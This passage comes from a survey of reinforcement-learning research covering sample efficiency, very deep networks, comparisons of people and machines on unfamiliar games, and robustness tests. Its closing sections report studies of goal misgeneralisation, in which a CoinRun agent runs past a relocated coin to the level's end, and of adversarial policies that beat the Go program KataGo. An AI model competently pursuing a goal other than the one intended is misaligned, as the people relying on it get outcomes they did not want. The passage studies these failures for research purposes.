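Scores for the same agent also vary between papers. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports a mean of 1.25 for DreamerV3 instead of 1.12, and 0.93 for its new variant of Q-learning. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports that with 2.5 million steps per game, 25 times the usual limit, DreamerV3 reaches a mean of 3.74, Rainbow 1.08 and DQN 0.25. PPO scores −0.09, worse than random play, probably because of an unsuitable setup as well as slow learning.

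### Paying for samples with computation

Most of these methods reduce the amount of play by doing more computation per step, but some use that computation more efficiently than others. Schwarzer and colleagues report that an EfficientZero run needed 8.5 hours on four graphics cards and about 512 processor cores. IRIS, an agent with a transformer as its world model, took a week on half of an A100 graphics card. BBF got a score similar to EfficientZero's in ten hours on half of an A100, without a world model or search.

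BBF also uses a larger network than its predecessors. *Reinforcement Learning* ranks this as BBF's most important change, ahead of the higher replay ratio. However, a larger network helps only in combination with the other changes. When Schwarzer and colleagues widened the network of SR-SPR, the agent BBF is based on, its performance collapsed.

Feigenbaum and colleagues tested whether an even larger BBF would learn more from the same experience. They compared BBF with two agents about five times its size. Scaled BBF is a single, wider network, and MeanQ-BBF is an ensemble that averages the estimates of five BBF networks. All three used a replay ratio of 2 to save computation, with five runs per game.

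| Agent | Parameters | IQM | Graphics-card hours relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| Scaled BBF | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.03 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.11 |

Averaging helps because Q-learning bases its targets on the action with the highest estimated value. When the estimates are noisy, the highest is usually too high, and the error spreads to the estimates for earlier situations. The average of five estimates is less noisy, provided their errors are not all the same. Feigenbaum and colleagues therefore gave each network its own replay store, sampling priorities and self-prediction module. The amount of computation grows faster than the number of networks, since each of the five needs estimates from all five to compute its targets.

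The ensemble outscored BBF on 15 of the 26 games. By average score, it beat the human reference on ten games and BBF did so on nine, so most of the improvement was on games where both agents beat the reference or both fell short of it. The wider network outscored BBF on 11 games but did very badly on a few others, including Boxing, where the average fell from 82.7 to 8.9.

Feigenbaum and colleagues think the wider network probably scored poorly because it overfitted. They kept the settings that suited the smaller network, so their experiment does not rule out that a single large network could work. Besides differing in size from BBF, the ensemble left out two of BBF's stabilising techniques, which averaging was meant to replace.

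Increasing replay seems to give a similar gain with less computation. Raising BBF's replay ratio from 2 to 8 gives an IQM above 1.0 and takes about four times as much computation, judging by the running times Schwarzer and colleagues report. The ensemble took eight times as much computation to reach 0.96. These results come from different papers, and the two methods might work better together, as Feigenbaum and colleagues expect.

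Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much experience costs to collect. In an emulator, letting a simple agent play for longer can be cheaper. On a robot, eight times the computation may cost less than another day of operation, but learning also has to keep pace with the incoming experience. BBF takes ten hours to learn from less than two hours of play, so on that hardware it would be more than five times too slow to learn in real time.

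### How quickly sample efficiency has improved

Dorner made the main attempt to measure the rate of progress, using results published up to 2020. Dorner used published learning curves to find how many samples each algorithm needed to reach a fixed level of performance, then fitted an exponential trend to the best result at each date. On Atari, sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the target score, and every 11 months when the target was DQN's score. On simulated control tasks, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the agent receives the exact state and every 4 to 9 months when it learns from images.

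The largest Atari projects also increased their training experience from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion in about five years. The best median score doubled about every 12 months when experience was unlimited, but only every 23 months when it was limited to 200 million frames. Dorner concluded that roughly half of the progress came from using more samples, and the rest from better algorithms and more computation.

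No later study has repeated this survey, but BBF allows a rough check. Schwarzer and colleagues report that BBF approximately matched DQN with a five-hundredth of the experience. DQN was published in February 2015 and BBF in May 2023, so sample efficiency doubled about every 11 months, the same as Dorner's figure. The agreement is partly luck, since two data points cannot establish a trend and the studies use different averages. The small gains on Atari 100k since 2023 suggest slower progress, although a score at a fixed budget does not directly measure how many samples an agent would save.

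Dorner warned against extrapolating the trends. On one walking task, the trend implied that within six and a half years an agent would learn from a single sample, which is almost certainly impossible. Much of the measured gain might also come from tuning settings for low-data tests, which can be done only a limited number of times.

### Networks with up to 1,024 layers

The wider BBF failed, but Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, found that reinforcement learning can use very large networks if the objective changes. They trained networks of up to 1,024 layers, while most agents that receive a simulated robot's exact state have networks of two to five.

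Their agents learn to reach goals without a designed reward or any demonstrations. The method, contrastive reinforcement learning, turns the problem into one of classification. Suppose a simulated robot takes action *a* in state *s* and later passes through some position *g*. The critic has to pick *g* out of a set of positions *g*₁, …, *g*ₖ, with the others taken from unrelated episodes:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{f(s,a,g)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(s,a,g_j)}}$$

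Here *f* is the critic's score for how well the action fits the goal. The policy learns to choose actions that score highly for its assigned goal. Every episode provides training examples, even if the robot never reaches that goal.

Deepening the networks from the usual four layers to as many as 64 improved performance two- to fivefold on robot-arm tasks, more than 20-fold in long mazes and more than 50-fold on some tasks with a simulated humanoid. Improvement often came in jumps. With four layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over a wall in a maze, and performance in that maze was still rising at 1,024. The policy network became unstable at that depth, so Wang and colleagues kept it at 512 layers and deepened only the critic.

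The largest ratios partly reflect how badly the small networks did. The score is the number of steps out of 1,000 that the agent spends near the goal, so a 50-fold improvement is possible only if the small network scored 20 or less. The Decoder's *RL agents go from face-planting to parkour* reports an improvement of over 1,000-fold on the hardest task, which would mean the small network averaged less than one step near the goal.

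Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard off-policy method that learns values from reward, gained nothing from more than four layers and sometimes got worse. The same was true of SAC and TD3 with hindsight experience replay, which treats whatever position the agent reached as the goal. Simple imitation of past behaviour towards a goal improved with depth but failed completely in some environments. Wang and colleagues conclude that the self-supervised objective is essential.

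To find out why depth helps, researchers trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, collected by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. A deep network therefore learns more from good data, but it has to explore well enough to find that data. This may be why depth brought little benefit in preliminary tests on fixed datasets.

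These results are better evidence about what an agent can eventually learn than about how little experience it needs. The experiments relied on fast simulators that generate large amounts of experience. In the humanoid mazes, SAC learned faster at first, and the deep networks caught up later.

### Known games and cheap steps

The two-hour limit applies to a single training run and doesn't count the runs that researchers used to design the agent. Feigenbaum and colleagues' comparison alone involved 390 runs (three agents, 26 games and five repetitions), or about 30 days of continuous play. Dorner makes the same point about OpenAI Five, which learned to play the video game Dota 2. Its developers kept changing the network during the original training, and retraining the final version took less than a third as long.

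Years of work on the same 26 games could also produce agents that suit those games and few others. Schwarzer and colleagues checked this by running BBF on 29 other Atari games. They also added sticky actions, which repeat the previous action a quarter of the time instead of taking the agent's choice. The new games were considerably harder, but BBF still roughly matched a DQN agent with 500 times its experience, and sticky actions made little difference. BBF's design therefore works on Atari games in general. The check doesn't show that its settings would suit a robot, because all the games are for the same console and BBF learned each one separately.

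Agents can also make mistakes without lasting consequences, since a lost game restarts immediately. Dorner cites a system that generated a billion frames of a simulated environment for $25. An agent can therefore begin with random actions, which is often not feasible on a real machine.

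## People and machines learning the same unfamiliar games

The human reference scores for Atari 100k measure how well a professional tester played after practising, but not how quickly the tester learned. To compare learning speed, researchers give people and machines the same new game and count the actions each needs to win. A network that starts with random weights usually needs many times more actions than a person, but some language models now need about the same number as a person.

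### What people already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people's speed depends on earlier knowledge by changing how a small platform game looked. Some versions replaced recognisable things such as ladders with plain coloured blocks, and others made it hard to see which parts of the screen were objects. People finished the original game in about two minutes but needed more than 20 when the researchers hid enough of these cues. Players relied heavily on general expectations, for example that a screen contains separate objects and that things that look alike behave alike.

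Even in the disguised game, people knew that games have goals and that pressing a key probably moves something, so prior knowledge also contributed to their 20-minute result.

If prior knowledge helps people learn games quickly, a program with similar knowledge should also learn quickly. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduces such a program, the Explore-Model-Plan Agent (EMPA). It plays games written in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which defines a game by its types of object, the rules for what happens when two objects touch, and the conditions for winning and losing.

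EMPA starts with an ontology, a list of the kinds of object and rule that the language allows, and works out which apply to the current game. If its character touches a yellow square and dies, EMPA raises the probability of rules under which yellow squares are deadly. It then simulates sequences of actions under the rules it has inferred and chooses a promising one. It also explores by touching objects whose effects are still uncertain. On 90 games of this kind, it learned about as efficiently as people.

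The ontology lets EMPA learn from less experience because one rule covers many situations. EMPA can learn about yellow squares everywhere on the board from a single death, whereas an agent that learns a table has to learn about each position separately. But the designers wrote the ontology by hand, in the same language as the games, so the correct rules are always among EMPA's hypotheses, which would not be guaranteed for a robot in a kitchen.

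### Reasoning models against deep RL agents

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people with EMPA, two deep RL agents and eight reasoning models on VGDL games. The deep RL agents were Double DQN, a version of DQN that is less prone to overestimating values, and EfficientZero V2. The reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering, were five sizes of Qwen 3.5 and three versions of DeepSeek.

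The human data came from 32 people who played while lying in a brain scanner. Each person played six games of nine levels, with 60 seconds per level, and later levels introduced new rules. The objects were coloured squares, and the players had to discover what each colour did. In Bait, for example, the player must collect a key and reach a door, and can fill deadly holes by pushing boxes into them. There were seven titles in total, although the paper counts twelve games. Everyone played the same five, and the sixth was one title for a group of 11 people and another for the other 21.

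The reasoning models learned in context, adapting to the record of play in their input without any change to their weights. In one run of a game called Zelda, the prompt did not state which object DeepSeek V3.2 controlled. The model chose "up", the dark blue object moved up one square, and the model's written reasoning identified that object as the player. The model then collected the orange object, took it to the green one and won after 33 steps. Its notes recorded this sequence as the probable goal. When the character later died on touching a gold object, the notes listed gold as dangerous.

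The models depended heavily on this written reasoning. When Botos and colleagues switched it off, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 18 percent of levels instead of 65 percent, and the largest Qwen model solved 19 percent instead of 55 percent.

| Learner | Distance from the human distribution | Steps to first win | Share of all levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 73 | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.28 | 65 | at most 55% |
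| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.28 to 0.65 | 71 | 65% |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 312 | 64% |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 4,657 | 28% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22 | 173 after warm-up | not given |

The step counts are medians for each game, averaged over the games, and cover only levels that the learner eventually won. The distance compares whole distributions by measuring how far, on a logarithmic scale, a learner's step counts would have to shift to match the human ones. The paper does not give the base of the logarithm, but natural logarithms fit the step counts best. If they were used, a distance of 3.07 means that the counts typically differ by a factor of about 22, and 0.28 by a factor of about 1.3. EMPA's figures are hard to reconcile, because its distance of 0.49 suggests a factor of 1.6 but its typical count is more than four times the human one.

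EfficientZero V2 has the largest distance but a fairly low step count. Botos and colleagues gave it three easier practice levels for each game. The distance includes the steps it spent on them, but the count of 173 apparently does not. After this practice, it won new levels of several games in about as many steps as people did (66 versus 71 in Helper, for example). Much of its slowness therefore comes from learning the basics of a game, where people and language models benefit most from what they already know.

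Poor tuning probably does not explain the deep RL results. Botos and colleagues searched 256 configurations of each agent for every game. They also corrected seven errors in the Double DQN code from an earlier comparison with people, including one that restricted random exploration to two of the six actions. The difficulty of recognizing objects in images cannot explain much either, because both agents received a separate grid for each type of object instead of an image.

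### Two solve rates for the same model

The paper gives two solve rates for DeepSeek V3.2, 65 percent and 87 percent. The lower rate is 70 of 108 levels (nine levels in each of 12 runs). A model had to win a level twice in a row to advance, and the lower rate counts the levels it never reached as failures. The higher rate is an average over games and seems to include only the levels the model reached.

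The paper does not explain the difference, but the results for the smallest model support this reading. Qwen3.5-9B won 12 of the 108 levels, or 11 percent, but the table of averages lists its solve rate as 50 percent. If each of its 12 runs ended on one level it could not win, it would have attempted 24 levels and won half of them.

Neither rate is directly comparable with the human figure of 75 percent. People moved on after 60 seconds whether or not they had won, so they attempted every level and could fail one but win the next. Compared with the human figure, 65 percent therefore understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's performance, and 87 percent overstates it because it leaves out the later levels, which tend to be harder. Speed and reliability also differ. DeepSeek's step counts were the closest to the human ones, but at least three other models solved as many levels or more.

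### Repeated wins and unequal conditions

People improved more than the reasoning models once they had won a level. Their later wins on the same level took a median of 32 steps, compared with 45 to 88 for the reasoning models, 34 for EMPA, 40 for EfficientZero V2 and 189 for Double DQN. Some reasoning models replayed the whole winning route, detours included, even when a shorter one had appeared in their reasoning. The larger Qwen models did this less often, and the DeepSeek models almost never did.

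The conditions also differed in ways that probably helped the models. People had to recognise coloured squares and react within a minute, whereas the models received text listing each object's colour and position and could reason at length before every move. The prompt in the main comparison also described how grid games generally work and gave hints on discovering the rules. The Zelda run above used a shorter prompt without this help, so a model can manage without it, but one run is not enough to show how much the hints matter on average.

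The brain scans provide weaker evidence about learning. Botos and colleagues fed the record of human play to the models and found that the models' internal activity predicted the players' brain activity about ten times better than the deep RL agents' did. The predictions were almost as good when the model saw only a tenth of the preceding play, so the result concerns how a model represents the current state of a game and has little bearing on how it learns the rules.

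### One hundred seconds of human play

*PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how much experience a deep RL agent needs to match a short period of human play. The software uses a language model to write small browser games that both people and agents can play. Twenty people, told only the controls, played eight games for 100 seconds each. The researchers then trained agents on the same games with two policy-gradient methods, PPO and IMPALA.

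At least one of the two agents, PPO and IMPALA, reached the average human score on six of the eight games. Neither reached it on a cave-flying game or on VVVVVV, in which the player flips gravity. PPO needed one million steps to match the human average on a version of Flappy Bird, and IMPALA needed 81 million on CoinRun, a platform game. If the games ran at 60 frames a second, which is usual in a browser, each person had about 6,000 steps. PPO would then have needed about 170 times as much experience as a person on Flappy Bird, and IMPALA about 13,500 times as much on CoinRun.

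Training took little time despite the large number of steps. Truong and colleagues report average training speeds of 68,000 steps a second for PPO and 350,000 for IMPALA on a machine with four graphics cards. At those speeds, a million steps take PPO about 15 seconds, and 81 million take IMPALA less than four minutes.

The study is a small demonstration with no tuning for individual games, so better agents would narrow the gap. The human average is also a fairly low target, because it includes each person's first attempts. But several of the games imitate well-known ones such as Breakout and Flappy Bird, so some participants had probably played something similar.

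### How ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) compares how many actions an agent and a person need when they first meet a game, whereas most language-model benchmarks count correct answers. The benchmark has 135 games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out even the goal. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols but kept basic ideas such as objects and gravity, which are close to the general expectations that Dubey and colleagues found to be important.

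Ten members of the public try each game once, without practice. For each level, the foundation ranks only the people who finished it by their number of actions and uses the upper median, which is the third of five, as the human baseline. The foundation says people can solve 100 percent of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten testers completed each game. A typical person might not complete them all.

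If the baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the ratio is one half, which is squared to give a score of 25 percent for the level. An agent that took 100 actions would score 4 percent, and the foundation ends the attempt at that point to limit costs. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so an agent that completes three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 percent.

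The score therefore depends on how many actions an agent takes as well as how many levels it finishes. An agent that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as a human scores only 25 percent, less than the agent that got stuck after three levels.

### From 0.5 percent to 62.7 percent in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40 percent, GPT-5.4 0.20 percent and Grok 4.20 0.10 percent. Later reports from the ARC Prize Foundation show much higher scores. *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports 30.16 percent for the model it is named after, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra with one test harness and 99.9 percent with another.

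A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and manages the record of earlier moves. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness and 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so the foundation treats its results as the ones that can be compared directly. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing what stays in the model's input. Both results date from the same day, so the difference comes from the harness, not later progress in the model.

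The record matters because each screen has 4,096 cells and a long game soon fills a model's input. A model that loses track of what it has tried may use actions rediscovering the same rule. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a more extreme example of sensitivity to the harness. With one built at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The researchers had developed the harness on a few public games, and the foundation concludes that such gains do not carry over reliably.

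The 62.7 percent score is the better figure for comparing models. If Astra had finished every level at the same pace relative to people, this score would mean it took about 1.26 times as many actions as they did. Astra could also have got the same score by matching people on most levels and failing the rest.

Some of the rise may come from training on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier puzzle benchmarks, because Gemini 3 used the puzzles' numerical colour code in its reasoning although the code was not in the prompt. Keeping games private prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but developers can still generate many similar games for training.

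StochasticGoose, a small reinforcement-learning agent, won a preview contest in 2025 with a score of 12.58 percent on three hidden games. It trained an image network to predict which actions would change the screen. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it tried as many actions as possible to find a winning combination. This exploration was useful but much slower than human learning. The contest and the release scores used different games, so the result does not rank StochasticGoose above the language models of March 2026.

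### Games with misleading rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games in which ordinary knowledge is often no help or even misleading. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not. Each player gets five attempts at each game, or ten at each of the five hardest, and can use what earlier attempts revealed. The language-model agents do this without any change to their weights.

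The agents learned from experience. Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, improved by 16.9 points between its early and late attempts when the complete record of previous attempts stayed in its input, but by only 0.3 points when it started each attempt without that record. For this model, keeping the full record also worked better than any of the methods that condensed it into lessons or strategies. A condensed lesson can be wrong, and the agent has difficulty correcting it without the original evidence. After one combination failed in a gem-making game, an agent ruled out many untested combinations in its notes, including one that would have worked.

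Li and colleagues report that the best people outperform the best agents. The top human player in each game reached a peak score of 84.3 on average, against 81.8 for the best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in the Claude Code software. The human score uses the best of 21 to 30 college students in each game, while the agent's score is an average over three runs. The top five students averaged 75.1, below the agent, so a typical student probably scored lower still.

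The agent also averaged more points over all attempts, 62.3 against 53.5 for the top students. The students improved slightly faster, by 7.3 points per attempt compared with 6.6. They also varied their actions more, while agents more often kept to a strategy that partly worked. After a worse attempt, the top three students set a new personal best 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the agents.

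Some agents also learned more slowly when the characters or layout changed between attempts but the rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement fell from 4.9 to 2.2 points per attempt, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. Learning slowed partly because agents remembered which choice had worked, such as a position on a menu, but not why it had worked.

### When the count leaves out pretraining

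All these comparisons count only experience in the new game, so they leave out a language model's pretraining data and a person's years of earlier experience. DeepSeek V4-Pro's 65 steps, compared with Double DQN's 4,657, are a real advantage when only the amount of new interaction matters, but they are not evidence that its learning algorithm is more efficient.

Comparisons between people and language models have a similar limit. If both need about 70 steps, they use what they know equally fast, but they may have needed very different amounts of experience to learn it.

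The count also assumes that the game is new. The VGDL rule files are public and may be in pretraining data, although the colour names make them harder to recognise. The private games of *ARC-AGI-3* and the invented rules of *Learn2Play Bench* are better protected, at least until developers train on similar games.

A clearer test is to train the same network with and without pretraining. Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, using a small world model that predicts the next screen of an ARC-AGI-3 game. They identified 69 rules in 20 games, such as a tile rotating whatever lands on it, and counted how many times the model had to see each rule in action before it reliably predicted the effect. The pretrained versions had learned from recordings of people playing other games in the benchmark.

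| Version of the model | Accuracy before seeing a rule in action | Accuracy over all occurrences | Rules never learned reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, keeps learning | 3.7% | 69.1% | 18.8% |
| Random start, keeps learning | 3.9% | 35.0% | 51.2% |
| Pretrained, weights fixed | 1.8% | 18.4% | 85.5% |

Pretraining gave the model almost no advance knowledge of the new rules, since both versions that kept learning began at about 4 percent. But the pretrained version then learned much faster, and half of the rules it mastered took no more than about 80 exposures each.

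The result is more about predicting the games than playing them. The model watched recordings of human players, so it did not have to explore or find the goal. When Onoda and colleagues used it to guide a simple search program on the public games, the program's score tripled, mostly because the model kept learning during play. The model also made 20 weight updates after every step. Its pretraining games were much closer to the test games than internet text is, so the experiment does not show how much of a language model's learning speed comes from text.

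## Tests of trained agents under changed conditions

A trained agent can score highly and still fail when something about its task changes. It may have memorised its training levels, or it may rely on an incidental cue, such as a colour that coincided with success in training. It may also have learned to pursue the wrong goal competently. An agent that beats ordinary opponents may lose to one that searches for its weaknesses. Researchers usually test for these failures by fixing the agent's weights after training and then changing the conditions.

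### Training levels and new levels

Standard Atari experiments train and test an agent on the same game, so an agent can score highly either by learning to play or by memorising a good sequence of moves. To tell the two apart, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a platform game called CoinRun. The character starts at the far left and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. The software can generate as many levels as the researchers want, so they can test the agent on levels it has not trained on.

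They trained PPO agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited supply. Every agent practised for 256 million steps, so the agents differed in the variety of their experience but not in its amount. The researchers also compared two image networks, the three-layer one from DQN and a deeper one from IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved:

| Levels in training | DQN network, training levels | DQN network, new levels | IMPALA network, training levels | IMPALA network, new levels |
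|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels failed on fewer than 1 percent of those levels and on a third of new ones. More practice on the same levels would probably not have helped much. Agents with an unlimited supply of levels played about two million during training, which suggests that an agent with only 100 levels played each one roughly 20,000 times.

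The number of training levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only the cells around it, Cobbe and colleagues still measured a gap of 12 percentage points between training and test performance with 16,000 training levels, but none with 128,000.

A small gap between scores on training levels and new levels does not always mean that the agent plays well. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, agents trained on 6,400 levels scored 11.7 on those levels and 11.4 on new ones. Agents trained on unlimited levels scored about 16 on both, so the first group still had a lot to learn even though it had stopped memorising levels.

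*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to Procgen, a collection of 16 games with generated levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their training and test scores. In many of the games, adding levels beyond a certain number also raised the score on the training levels. This is unusual because other machine-learning models generally fit a larger training set less closely. The researchers attribute it to the range of difficulty in a large set, which lets the agent learn a skill on easy levels and use it on harder ones.

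In another Procgen experiment, agents played the same levels in the same order every episode, much as they would in an Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Atari scores may overstate skill for the same reason, though Procgen does not measure by how much.

### Easier versions of Atari games

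New levels can be harder than familiar ones, so a lower score on them does not prove that the agent relied on the wrong cues. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore tested agents mostly on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. Their software, HackAtari, can recolour objects, remove enemies or stop things from moving by overwriting values in the emulated console's memory while the game runs.

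In Pong, for example, the computer's paddle follows the ball, so its position shows the ball's height. In the modified game, that paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The agent can still see the ball and its own paddle, which is all it needs, but PPO's score fell from 18 to −15 on a scale from −21 to 21. The agent had apparently learned to rely on the position of the computer's paddle instead of the ball's.

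Blüml and colleagues measure each loss relative to random play, because the change can make the game easier or harder for a random player too:

$$\text{performance change} = \frac{(M_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|}$$

Here M is the agent's score and R is the score of random play, each measured in both the modified and original games. A result of −100 percent means the agent does no better than random play in the modified game. In Pong, random play scores −20.6 in both versions, so PPO's performance change is −85 percent.

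The researchers also recruited people online, who practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played it for another 15. After that, they played a modified version for 15 minutes. The study covered 15 games, with at least eight people per game, although the paper gives the total as 128, 134 and 160 in different places. These are some of the scores:

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, modified | People, original | People, modified |
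|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the player | 18 | −15 | −15 | −12 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stay still | 301 | 9 | 1,373 | 7,540 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 238 | 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 | 357 | 997 | 674 |

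People improved on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA was the most robust of the deep RL agents, but its performance fell by more than half on ten games. It still outperformed expert players on average over a larger set of modifications, partly because it had started far ahead of them on some games.

The participants were mostly weak players, as the Pong and Breakout scores show, so the comparison is more informative about adaptation than about skill. By the published scores, PPO did better than the participants on 12 of the 15 original games. On the modified games, it did better on only two and roughly tied with them on Boxing.

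People also had an advantage because they could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the modified game, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The study therefore shows that people cope better with such changes, but not how much of their better performance comes from earlier learning and how much from learning during the test.

Some modifications also change more than a cue. In Kangaroo, a mother has to reach her child, but she also scores points by punching enemies. Blüml and colleagues note that the agents prioritize killing enemies over rescuing the child. Removing the enemies removes those points, so a score of 0 reflects what the game rewards as well as a failure to adapt. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, people's performance fell by 37 percent and PPO's by 98 percent, so the maze is not clearly a simplification.

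Purely visual changes give the clearest evidence that agents rely on incidental cues. In Boxing, PPO fell from 99 points to −1 when the boxer it controlled turned red. DQN lost about 70 percent of its performance in Space Invaders when the shields moved by a single pixel, a change that people often do not notice. PPO's score did not fall in that test, so agents that play the same game can depend on different details.

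Agents that receive masks showing where the objects are, without colours or background, handle such changes much better. One of these agents scored 259 in the original Breakout and 256 with the red paddle and ball. But it scored 0 in Kangaroo without enemies, down from 8,425. An agent that receives no colour information can still depend on how the enemies behave.

It is not clear why IMPALA did better than the others. The paper attributes the result to IMPALA's network in one place and to its training algorithm in another, and the main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether PPO used a similar network.

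*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 15 Atari games rewritten from scratch. PPO agents again did worse on most of the modified versions, including simplified ones. This makes it unlikely that the earlier result came from overwriting the console's memory, although several researchers worked on both studies. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change a game's goal or best strategy, so they are not fair tests of robustness.

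Testing many variations has also become easier. Truong and colleagues have a language model write new versions of a game, usually from a single prompt.

### Running past the coin

*Goal misgeneralisation* is a failure in which an agent remains competent under new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on CoinRun with the coin at the end of each level, as usual, and then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a similar experiment, a simulated mouse trained with the cheese always in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

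The researchers distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Here the agent could still avoid obstacles and cross the level. In practice, a capable agent with the wrong goal may do more harm than one that stops working.

More training on the same kind of level does not solve the problem, because getting the coin and reaching the end earn the same reward there. Let J be the expected return, as before, and θ the network's weights. If the two goals give equal rewards in every possible training episode, then for any weights

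$$J_{\text{coin}}(\theta) = J_{\text{end}}(\theta), \qquad \nabla J_{\text{coin}}(\theta) = \nabla J_{\text{end}}(\theta)$$

The policy gradient is the same for both goals, so the training data cannot determine which one the agent learns. That depends on other things, such as which goal is easier for the network to learn. The reward is correct, unlike in Irpan's example of the robot that learned to tip a block over.

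A later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels, far more than were needed to prevent memorisation in the earlier experiments. When the coin was moved, the agent collected it in 59.13 percent of levels. A simple program that cycled between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50 percent, because the coin is often on the way. The paper suggests that the agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

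Slightly varying the coin's position during training helps much more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the last 20 percent of each training level, which was enough for the agent to go for coins anywhere in a level. An agent that only heads for the end will sometimes miss such a coin and lose the reward, so the two goals no longer earn the same reward in training.

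The difficulty is knowing what to vary. The 100,000 levels differed in layout and obstacles but not in the position of the coin, which mattered most. Designers can spot and remove such a coincidence in a game this simple, but in a more complicated task they may not notice it until the agent fails.

Alternatively, the agent can keep learning in the new conditions without reward. *CoinRun* describes an agent trained this way that went back for a coin where the standard agent got stuck.

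### A superhuman Go program and its attackers

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, to test whether systems become more robust as they become more capable, as some people expect. Go is a favourable case for this view because opponents always try to exploit mistakes, so a program that wins consistently should have few weaknesses left.

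"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes policies trained only to beat the Go program KataGo. Training them took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. They won more than 99 percent of games when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead, and more than 97 percent when it searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

The attackers are generally weak at Go, and even amateurs can beat them, but they defeat KataGo by steering the game into situations it misjudges. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts also learned it and consistently beat many of these programs without a computer's help.

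The obvious defence is adversarial training, in which the program practises against the attack. KataGo agents trained this way still had the underlying weakness, which the researchers take as a sign that it is hard to repair. According to an announcement about KataGo cited in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the program "should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now". Cyclic groups are rings of connected stones, which KataGo tends to misjudge.

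These results are strong evidence that capability alone does not make a system robust. Search greatly strengthens KataGo's play but barely reduced the attackers' win rate. A program's average performance in ordinary games barely reflects the few positions where it plays badly, because ordinary opponents rarely reach them.

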